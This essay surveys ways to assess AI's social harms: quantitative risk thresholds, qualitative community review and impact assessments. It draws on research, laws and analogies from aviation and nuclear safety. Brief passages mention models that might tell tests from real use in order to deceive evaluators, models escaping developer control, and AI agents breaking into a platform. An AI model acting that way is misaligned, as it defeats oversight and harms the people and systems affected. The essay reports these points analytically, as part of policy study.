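# Measuring the social harms of AI: numerical thresholds, qualitative review and impact assessment

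## Social harms and three ways of assessing them

The social harms of artificial intelligence are the damage that AI systems do to people's opportunities, standing, relationships and wellbeing, and to the institutions they share. The term excludes physical injury and loss of property. A hiring program that passes over qualified women does social harm, and so does a chatbot that draws a lonely user away from friends. People disagree about how to tell when a system does too much social harm. Some would measure its effects and set a numerical limit. Others would have informed people examine the system where it is used. Still others would require whoever builds or uses it to assess its impact.

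The disagreement matters in practice because several kinds of decision require a test of what is acceptable. A company that releases a model accepts some risk, yet Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to state when severe risks would become intolerable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that legislation such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly requires frameworks of this kind. Auditors also need a standard for judging systems. The evidence available to all of them is patchy. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and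 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They found that developers' own reporting on social impact was sparse, often superficial, and in decline on bias and environmental impact.

### Five classes of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, largely from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five classes. They define harm as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world, rather than as a property of the software.

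Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from people in already disadvantaged groups, for example by wrongly denying them mortgages, welfare benefits or kidney transplants. Representational harm is damage to a group's standing. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that online searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for names common among white Americans. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some groups than for others. Research that Shelby and colleagues cite found that speech recognition software had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and some users respond by changing how they talk.

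Interpersonal harm covers damage to relations between people, and to a person's sense of self and control. For example, one woman left a controlling boyfriend, who then began to appear wherever she went. After her car's air conditioning kept failing, she learned from customer support that a second person was connecting to the car through its app. Social system harm builds up across a society, often without any single identifiable incident. One example is automated accounts that spread propaganda, harass opponents and create an illusion of wide agreement.

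The classes overlap. Speech recognition that fails on some accents is annoying in a kitchen, but it can keep someone from getting a job when an employer uses it on video applications. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80 percent of the articles they coded. Their taxonomy is somewhat wider than social harm as defined above, because it also includes collisions and pollution.

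### From a property of a system to a harm

Measuring these harms requires something countable that bears on them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, set out the steps using concepts from system safety engineering, which studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organizations. They start with an observable property of the system. A metric is a rule for assigning a number to that property, and a criterion is the standard for judging whether the number is within safe bounds. A number outside those bounds signals a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to the harm people experience.

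A bank might use a model to decide on loans. The property of interest is how approvals fall across two groups of applicants, and one metric for it is the ratio of the two approval rates. If the model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 42% in the other, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70. The bank's criterion might be equal rates, which statisticians call demographic parity, or a looser rule that the ratio should be at least 0.8. A ratio of 0.70 fails both criteria and indicates a hazard, which is that one group is getting disproportionately few loans. The harm comes later, to particular people, such as a family that cannot buy a house.

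The hazard and the harm do not always occur together. A refused applicant may get the same loan from another bank the next day, and a bank with equal approval rates across groups can still wrongly refuse many applicants. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 published measures and found an explicit criterion for only about 27 percent.

The choice of metric is also open to dispute. Instead of approval rates, the bank could compare error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model turns down in each group. If the groups differ in their repayment records, equalizing either approval rates or error rates will usually make the other unequal. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, observe that many fairness metrics are incompatible in this way and that no definition of fairness is universally accepted. Social scientists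 call fairness a construct, an abstract concept that one can measure only through observable signs. The approval ratio is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for fairness. A metric has construct validity to the degree that it captures the construct.

Harm is harder to predict from the properties of a general-purpose model, because the developer often does not know where people will use it. Reuel and colleagues distinguish evaluations of a model's properties, such as a tendency to produce stereotypes, from evaluations of its effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. Those effects depend on how and where people use the model. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on ten years of community-led audits, argues that evaluators focus mostly on models when they should be examining impacts, and says that impact data "does not even exist."

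### Kinds of threshold

A threshold is a value of a metric, or a described level of capability or risk, that triggers a stated consequence, such as requiring a company to add safeguards, delay a release or file a report. The information needed to use a threshold depends heavily on what it applies to.

A capability threshold is defined by what a system can do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies capability thresholds as the most common kind in developers' frameworks. They are attractive because a company can test capabilities before release. But capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many people want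 to misuse the system and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold limits the combined likelihood and severity of a harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

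For AI, Anterola and colleagues propose to calculate expected harm separately for each route by which someone might misuse a system:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt one kind of fraud 10,000 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and take $5,000 on each success. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If an AI system doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $3 million, so the system's contribution is the difference, $2 million. Adding up these differences over all routes gives a total to compare with the limit.

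The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their own model of cyberattacks as illustrations, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure. Developers have mostly not tried to produce such estimates. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without quantifying it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, although that developer had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

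Outcome thresholds apply to what has already happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined several of them, including SB 53's figures of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. European rules for financial firms use far lower thresholds and cover several dimensions, including computer failures that affect more than 100,000 clients or last more than 24 hours. Social harms tend not to meet thresholds like SB 53's. At its peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 deepfake images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues estimated that one such image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale and the whole run 4 or 5, but SB 53's thresholds apply to single incidents, with no provision for adding them up. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity also had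 no clear place on the scale they used.

Some thresholds, called alert thresholds, only trigger closer examination. For example, the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as one that may pose "systemic risk," and requires its provider to evaluate it further. The amount of computation is a very rough guide to danger, but a regulator can know it early.

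### Qualitative review and process-based assessment

Qualitative review relies on interviews, observation, expert judgment or deliberation, and it produces reasons and descriptions. Reviewers usually study a system in a particular setting. At the bank, a reviewer would talk to loan officers and to people the model had refused. The reviewer might learn that recent migrants give up before they apply because the form requires a document they do not have, a problem the approval ratio does not capture.

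Process-based assessment examines whether the people responsible for a system took the right steps, and does not require any particular measured outcome. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties and capabilities. An impact assessment is a process-based assessment with a required sequence of steps for foreseeing, recording and reducing a system's effects, usually before anyone uses it. Environmental and privacy law had similar assessments earlier. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues) treats impact assessment as a new way of regulating algorithmic systems in the public interest. Much depends on whether there is an accountability forum, a body that the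 assessor must answer to and that can question, judge and impose consequences.

A required assessment process can include numbers without setting a threshold. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with the ratios between them, and the employer must publish the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the ratios are, though separate laws against discrimination still apply.

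The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places a project in one of four impact levels, with thresholds at 25, 50 and 75 percent. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, including more human involvement in decisions. A department that scores at least 80 percent on safeguards may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A project with 90 risk points would therefore score 53 percent (level III) without the deduction and 45 percent (level II) with it. The numerical score depends on officials' answers and on the weights that the designers gave each question. Departments that do not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring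 option, so missing information can lower the score.

Severity ratings also combine numbers with judgment. For MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads public reports of AI incidents and rates each incident on 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT reports that the ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This suggests that the ratings are reasonably consistent, but also that they are estimates of what an expert would say.

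### The three positions

Advocates of measurable thresholds hold that evaluators should measure what systems do to people and set limits in advance, with consequences for any system that exceeds them. Advocates of qualitative review hold that how serious a social harm is depends on context that numbers leave out, so informed people, including those affected, must judge each case. Advocates of impact assessment hold that, where people cannot agree on a metric or limit, the law should require organizations to foresee, record and reduce harms, and to answer to someone for how they did so.

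Supporters of the three approaches disagree on empirical questions: whether existing metrics track the harms that people experience, whether reviewers who rely on judgment reach consistent conclusions that outsiders can check, and whether required assessments change what organizations build or only add paperwork. They also disagree about incentives. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed beforehand can stop a company from deciding in hindsight that whatever risk it ran was acceptable, but they concede that the same limit gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates. A further disagreement is over who should decide how much harm is too much, and what that person should do about harms that nobody yet knows how to measure well, such as manipulation or emotional dependence.

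## The case for measurable outcomes and thresholds

Much of the writing in favor of AI thresholds is about deaths and economic damage. Koessler and colleagues argued for thresholds with cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, though they think the same tools would probably work for many other harms to society. They accept that companies and regulators may want to begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as fatalities, but add that this is no reason to neglect discrimination, disinformation or societal disruption, for which someone must first develop suitable metrics. Their arguments need some adapting for a biased hiring tool or a manipulative chatbot, and some fit these cases better than others.

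### Why fix a limit in advance

The argument for precommitment is that a company will judge a risk more honestly before it has a finished model to release. This assumes that pressure to release makes the company more lenient about what is acceptable, and that abandoning a stated limit has legal or reputational consequences. The second assumption is doubtful for voluntary limits, because a company can rewrite its own policy.

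The public's view of what is acceptable can drift too. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity ask, in a case study of misinformation, whether it is already too late to set a limit. They think the answer might have been a clear yes less than a decade ago, but people have since grown used to social media and seem to tolerate more. They warn of a similar drift when evaluators compare each new model only with models already available. A rule that let each release raise the rate of false medical answers by one percentage point would permit a ten-point rise over ten releases.

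Once the limit is fixed, the pressure to release falls on the risk estimate instead. To resist it, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check a company's figures or produce their own. Companies could also bring in outside assessors, break a risk into stages, and have a different person estimate each stage. For a hiring tool, one assessor might estimate how often it underrates qualified applicants from some group, and another how often employers follow its ranking.

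Numbers also help people outside a company compare systems and see whether they are improving. If two banks publish approval ratios of 0.70 and 0.85, calculated the same way for similar applicants, a journalist knows which bank to question and can check again next year. Two written reviews by different panels would be much harder to compare. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars lost, lets a company hold different dangers to the same standard and divide its safety budget accordingly. They concede that risk estimates would achieve this without thresholds. Social harms also have no common unit, since nobody knows how many degrading images are as bad as one wrongly refused mortgage. Comparison therefore works best within a single kind of harm.

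The lack of agreed measures has already caused trouble in a security dispute. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique that prompted the order was dangerous, and pointed out that rival models could do the same. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that there was "no neutral way to settle it."

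Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas made a broader proposal that November, while Washington was debating whether to slow AI development. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), they called for a standardized, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Standardization matters to the case for thresholds because it lets readers compare companies' figures, and outside verification matters because a company with a limit to meet has a reason to report figures just inside it.

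Organizations can measure a harm without acting on it. The audit rules in New York City's hiring law, for example, require employers to publish their impact ratios but not to act on them. A threshold attaches a consequence to the number, on the premise that organizations will otherwise ignore bad results. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) takes a strong version of this position, arguing that legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds are the accountability practices that matter, because they give organizations a real incentive to behave accountably.

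Crossing a threshold can have consequences short of a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, get permission to continue, or run deeper tests with outside evaluators. They also like that a threshold leaves the choice of remedy open. A regulator can require a bank to bring its ratio above some level without telling it how to change the model, which gives the bank a reason to look for a cheap and effective fix. But the regulator needs considerable expertise to check whether the bank has succeeded.

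A stated limit also gives critics something specific to dispute. If a company announces that it will accept an approval ratio of 0.8, an advocacy group can argue for 0.9, object to measuring approval rates instead of error rates, or recalculate the ratio to check for mistakes. If the company says only that it weighed the risks and found them acceptable, critics cannot tell what would have changed its decision. This works only if the company publishes the limit and the data behind it, and critics have somewhere to take their complaints.

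The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave critics a chance to contest its safety goals for reactors before it adopted them in 1986. According to *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC sponsored two public workshops in 1981, collected public comments, held four public meetings in 1982 and then spent two years evaluating the goals.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

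The NRC sets its goals for reactor risk relative to risks that people already face. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The NRC applies the same fraction to cancer deaths. If a person's annual risk of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000, the limit for the reactor is 5 in 10 million.

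Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour also started from a view about overall safety. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the derivation. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together was fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has, by assumption, 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each one gets a hundredth of the total:

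$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration to aircraft manufacturers, allows less serious failures to happen more often. It permits a failure that causes some physical discomfort about once in 1,000 flight-hours, one that may injure passengers once in 100,000 hours, and one that seriously injures or kills a small number of people once in 10 million. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to failures that would kill two or more people.

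These limits depend on conditions that social harms often do not meet. Aviation authorities can calculate a crash rate because crashes are hard to miss and flight hours provide a denominator. It is much less clear how many times a chatbot manipulated someone last week, or what would count as one instance.

Aviation also has good records of past failures. For AI, Koessler and colleagues found little data from past incidents and a poor understanding of why systems fail. They also note that companies know how people use their models, while governments know more about malicious actors and society's weak points.

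The other missing condition is agreement about severity. Hardly anyone would dispute the FAA's ranking of discomfort, injury and death, but people agree much less about whether it is worse to demean a million people slightly or to deny a hundred people a loan.

Even in aviation, regulators do not rely on numbers alone. The FAA tells manufacturers that calculations should complement engineering judgment, not replace it, and that meeting the figures is some evidence of safety but not necessarily enough. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable a manufacturer calculates it to be. The FAA does not use probability limits for emergency lighting and the equipment that helps passengers escape, because evacuations vary too much for it to define suitable scenarios. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. Like evacuations, many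 social harms seem too varied for regulators to define suitable scenarios. An advocate of thresholds can accept that and still want limits for the harms that people can count.

Numerical limits can leave out serious social harms, as nuclear safety goals have. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, point out that traditional goals, including the NRC's, dealt only with deaths and cancers from radiation. The 2011 Fukushima accident posed limited direct danger of that kind, but it contaminated a large area and forced residents to leave for years, with devastating economic, social and cultural effects. Zheng and colleagues would keep numerical goals and add limits on large releases into the environment, such as the Japanese regulator's interim figure of 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137. The quantity of cesium released is a reasonable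 proxy for the damage to communities because contamination forces people to leave. It is harder to say whether AI's social harms have equally good proxies.

Zheng and colleagues also describe how a limit can discourage improvement. A common international target is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Japanese utilities already report rates between once in 100,000 and once in a million years, so the target would give them no reason to do better. A stricter target of once in a million years would tempt utilities to tailor their estimates, consciously or not.

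Operators can stop improving once they meet a fixed limit. British regulators partly avoid this problem because their limits do not end an operator's duties. Even when a plant's risk is below the "broadly acceptable" level, the operator must by law reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and can refuse an improvement only by showing that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A bank with an approval ratio of 0.81 could stop improving under a simple limit of 0.8, but under the British approach it would have to explain why it could not reach 0.9.

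### Thresholds for harms other than death

Raman and colleagues made one of the more ambitious attempts to extend thresholds to social harm. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After workshops with people from companies, universities, government and civil society, they widened it because they had come to expect the most likely serious harm to build up gradually from the use of AI in important areas of life. Their definition of an intolerable risk now includes severe harm to human rights, inequality, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms."

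A model crosses the proposed threshold for discrimination if bias tests show results outside the industry's accepted standards and the model also produces a substantial disparity in outcomes. Regular audits would then look for effects that accumulate over time. Raman and colleagues suggest that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 across groups usually indicates little disparity, a range whose lower end matches the four-fifths rule in American hiring law. They consider the ratio meaningful only if auditors also check combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together.

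The thresholds for other social harms are looser:

- **Toxic content:** the model complies with requests for illegal material, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or violations of human rights.
- **Misinformation:** false output causes immediate severe harm that faster spread could make worse, as with false claims about vaccines during a pandemic.
- **Job loss:** the system can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies, such as a basic income, and leaves large groups with no means to live.

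They propose specific numbers for other dangers. In their view, a model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of succeeding with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by at least 25 percentage points. For models that might deceive their evaluators, they tentatively suggest that a model should not be able to tell a test from real use 60 percent of the time or more. For misinformation, they offer a template in which a false claim's reach grows by *x* percent and engagement passes *y* percent, but they leave both values open.

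Raman and colleagues themselves say that a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Neither "a substantial number of jobs" nor "immediate severe harms" meets that standard. The threshold for discrimination comes closest, because auditors can count loans, job offers and arrests.

The recommendations are presented as a starting point, with thresholds that should be "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. They also call for supplementing the estimates with qualitative methods and involving vulnerable groups. Crossing a threshold would not always stop a release. For instance, if a model's answers were highly uncertain and the risk was high, the model would be barred from sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, but other uses would not be restricted. For social harms, the recommendations are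 most useful as a list of areas where limits need to be worked out.

Legislators have so far chosen harms that are easier to count. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, so the figures determine what they have to plan for and do not set a level of harm that the law forbids.

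Nearly all social harm falls outside this definition. Discrimination, degrading images, emotional dependence on a chatbot and loss of trust in public institutions do not count as injury or property damage. Even a large financial loss would not necessarily qualify. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100,000 people, and each loses $15,000 in wages. The total is $1.5 billion, but lost wages are not property damage, the rejections are not a single incident, and unfair screening is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

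Raman and colleagues cite a user who died by suicide after encouragement from a chatbot. Even 51 such deaths over a year would not count either, because each would be a separate incident.

SB 53 does not cover these harms, although other laws cover some of them, especially discrimination. A company that relied on SB 53 to decide which harms are serious would have little reason to look for the harms it leaves out.

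### The choice of a limit as a value judgment

Somebody had to choose 0.1 percent as the right fraction for reactors, because physics doesn't determine it. Deciding how much discrimination or manipulation is too much would require the same kind of choice. In *The Threshold Problem*, Freese (2026) objects that AI safety frameworks make this political choice look like engineering. Freese thinks the important questions are who benefits if a company goes ahead, who suffers if it was wrong, and who gets to decide that the trade was worth it. The person doing the calculation may have billions invested in continuing.

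Evidence from older industries supports the claim that limits reflect choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different industries and countries apply to accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference for the same number of deaths. People also agree more easily about deaths than about social harms such as insults or lost friendships.

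Koessler and colleagues accept that choosing a limit raises difficult moral questions, such as how much to value a human life and how cautious to be under uncertainty. They reply that companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model. The same reply applies to the other methods of assessment. A review panel accepts some harm to users when it lets a chatbot stay on the market, and an agency accepts some harm when it completes an impact assessment and goes ahead. On this view, a threshold only puts in writing a judgment that somebody would have made anyway.

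This seems right as an answer to the charge that thresholds are unusually political, but it is less convincing as a claim that they make the judgment more visible. A panel can publish its reasons, and people might learn more from those about who gets hurt than from a single figure. Many figures are totals or averages, which can hide who bears the harm. Suppose a regulator limits a speech recognizer's average error rate to 10 percent. A product with an error rate of 5 percent for nine-tenths of its users and 35 percent for the rest would pass, because its average is 8 percent.

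Threshold designers can partly fix this by setting a limit for each group, or a stricter one for people at particular risk. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals, prisons and other places with vulnerable people. Another difficulty, which Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, is that risk thresholds tend to put general welfare ahead of individual liberties. Someone who thinks a certain kind of treatment wrongs a person, however rarely it happens, will want it prohibited rather than permitted at a set rate.

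The two sides are closer than they first appear on who should set the thresholds. Raman and colleagues share the worry about developers setting their own limits. They argue that tolerance for risk varies between institutions and countries, and that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic elsewhere. If a system performs unequally across groups, it may also cause deep resentment where a group has a history of mistreatment. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate choice, but they want companies to start experimenting with limits now because they expect society to need a long time to agree on them.

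## The case for qualitative review

Advocates of qualitative review think that social harms usually cannot be defined without talking to the people they affect, and in that case deciding who should set a threshold does not help much. In their view, the same output can be harmless in one place and degrading in another, and many harms differ so much in kind that no common scale can rank them. They add that powerful organizations tend to decide which harms get attention, although the people who suffer a harm often notice it first.

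A British case partly supports the last claim. In August 2020 the government used an algorithm to predict students' results in school-leaving exams that it had canceled because of the pandemic. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) recounts that 40 percent of students received lower grades than expected, that poorer students fared worst, and that thousands protested until the government withdrew the grades. But officials could have calculated those disparities beforehand, so the case shows the value of listening to affected people more than it shows the limits of numerical measures.

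### Three premises about social harm

*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument briefly by criticising taxonomies of harms, such as the five classes of Shelby and colleagues, which evaluators use to decide what to test for. Most taxonomies cover a technology, such as language models or image generators. Berman and colleagues object that this makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and its developer the natural judge. A taxonomy could instead cover a social setting, such as schools or welfare offices.

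Advocates of qualitative review start from the premise that a system's social effects depend on its application and setting, and can't be fully determined in advance. A model affects people only once somebody builds it into a product and people use it. Evaluators who apply one country's categories everywhere may also spread that country's social divisions. Skin tone, for example, is a common measure of diversity in AI-generated images, but *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may not be an important distinction in many cultures.

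The premise that effects are indeterminate fits some harms better than others. A speech recognizer that makes nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers is likely to cause trouble almost anywhere, and a developer can discover the gap in a laboratory. The premise is also a problem for qualitative review, because if forecasts of social impact are as hard to verify as Berman and colleagues believe, forecasts by a panel of residents are hard to verify too.

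The next premise is that some impacts are incommensurable, meaning they can't be weighed in a common unit. Developers who want a model to work equally well in every language have a reason to collect more data in Indigenous languages. But some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities care more about managing their language data themselves, as part of passing on cultural knowledge, than about better language technology. An evaluator can measure how much worse a model performs in Māori than in English, but the measurement can't determine how much control a community should give up to close the gap. Berman and colleagues conclude that the community has to lead that decision.

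Experts will nevertheless place very different harms on one scale if asked. *Prioritizing the Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For each of 24 risks, MIT FutureTech asked them to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. Its examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The published paper reports that the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks.

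The survey's designers had already decided which harms to treat as equally severe, so the survey does not refute the premise. Taken literally, their definition equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. It gives no method for deciding how much democratic decline belongs in the same category. The answers can help a government choose which risks to examine first, but they are weak evidence about how to weigh one harm against another.

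The lack of a common scale for different harms is also a weaker objection to thresholds than to adding harms into a total or ranking systems by a single score. A regulator can set separate limits on unequal error rates and degrading images.

Berman and colleagues' remaining premise is that questions about social impact are questions about power, because whoever writes the list of harms influences what evaluators look for. Once a method becomes standard, evaluators also have to work within its assumptions. Their example is cost-benefit analysis, which came to dominate environmental assessment and measures the environment's value in money.

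In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that supposedly objective risks result from human choices about what to name, measure and address. Company terms such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" draw attention to technical fixes and away from people's rights and their access to a remedy. If people think of risk as something inside a model, responsibility for managing it falls to the companies and the specialists who test their systems. They cite the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators described several human design decisions that had contributed to the break-in, but treated governance as out of scope.

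That incident was a security failure, so it is a better example of how experts define a problem than of social harm. A human rights approach also begins with a list that institutions wrote, although governments, not companies, negotiated it. Power affects qualitative reviews too, since someone has to choose the participants and the questions. But in an open interview, unlike a fixed test, a participant can raise a harm that the interviewer had not thought of.

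From these premises, Berman and colleagues conclude that society should put less effort into predicting harms and more into governing systems in use, with affected communities taking part in monitoring and deliberation. They would set up representative bodies first and use taxonomies only as one input. They leave the practical details to others. But monitoring usually detects a harm only after somebody has suffered it, so methods that work before release are still needed.

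### Workshops and fieldwork

Qadri and colleagues, who work at Google, studied how people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. Local research partners recruited 37 participants, seeking a mix of backgrounds that mattered in each country, such as religion, rather than a statistical sample. Each participant suggested images to generate, for example a group of Punjabi women at a particular mosque in Lahore. Participants commented on the results individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good" representation.

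To analyze the discussions, they used thematic analysis, a common technique in qualitative research. Researchers label passages of a transcript, group the labels into broader themes, and settle disagreements by discussion. They found five things that participants looked for:

- **Correctness:** Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has one particular shape, so a picture of it is right or wrong.
- **Missing elements:** one participant noticed that pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never included beaches.
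- **Specificity:** a sari might come from the wrong region of India.
- **Coherence:** one image showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody would do so.
- **Connotation:** every man in a set of Pakistani images had a beard, which participants linked to a Western stereotype.

Standard accuracy metrics mainly cover the first of these. Each picture of a bearded man could be accurate by itself, so a metric that checked images one at a time would miss the stereotype. A metric that counted hijabs as a sign of diversity could score images of Kashmir higher as they became more uniform. A participant from Kashmir explained that images of women in hijabs might add diversity elsewhere, but Muslims are the majority where she lives. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

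An advocate of metrics could reply that the share of bearded men is easy to count once somebody has pointed out the problem. That is a good reply, and it suggests using workshops to find harms and metrics to track them. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) explores a method of this kind, in which community members help design a scoring guide and an AI model applies it to images. Evaluators can repeat the test easily and compare the results.

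Some knowledge would probably be lost in a scoring guide. Participants in the South Asian workshops sometimes knew that an image was wrong but could explain it only by saying "there's a vibe." A scoring guide can also become outdated as participants' standards change, like the picture that one of them said looked like Pakistan in the 1970s.

The participants sometimes disagreed. When images showed Pakistani women only in traditional clothes, one participant defended them as typical, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society." Qadri and colleagues consider such disagreements useful because they reveal different views of what an image ought to show, which separate ratings can hide. But a developer still has to decide what the model will produce, and the study leaves open how best to use the results in design. Qadri and colleagues do not claim that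 their findings apply to other countries.

*Measuring Justice*, field notes from the research institute Data & Society on developing ways to assess algorithms, describes further problems with recruiting participants. Researchers may repeatedly ask the same civil rights groups to take part, often without pay. They may also treat a few people as if they represented a whole community and overlook disagreements within it, which can increase distrust. Paying participants and providing childcare would help with some of these problems, but researchers would still decide who counts as part of the community.

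Another difficulty for fieldwork is that researchers need the cooperation of a company or city government to see how a system works inside it. Data & Society's team worried that people might then see the team as rubber-stamping harmful systems. An assessor who depends on a company for access also has some reason to avoid offending it.

### Scenario writing

Workshops work well when participants have something to look at. When a technology is new or still changing, researchers can instead ask people to write stories about its possible effects. In *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) did this for generative AI in news. Through an online survey platform, they recruited 156 European Union residents, divided equally among news consumers, technology developers, and content creators such as journalists.

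The participants read about what generative AI can and cannot do, and wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters about its future harms. They then suggested ways to reduce the harms, said who should be responsible, and considered whether a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content would have changed the story. Each received £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories. The researchers removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed signs of being written by AI, which left 119.

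Two researchers independently coded 30 stories, compared their labels and agreed on a joint scheme. One of them then coded the rest, and all three authors reviewed the extracts. Harms to well-being, including depression, addiction to apps and harassment with fake images, were common in the news consumers' stories but marginal in those by developers and content creators. An assessment written only by developers might therefore have given little space to some of the most personal harms.

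The study's design may account for part of the difference. The researchers asked each group to write about a main character in its own role, so developers wrote about developers and news consumers about news consumers. The sample was also a poor match for the people most exposed to discrimination, since 106 of the 119 writers were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree.

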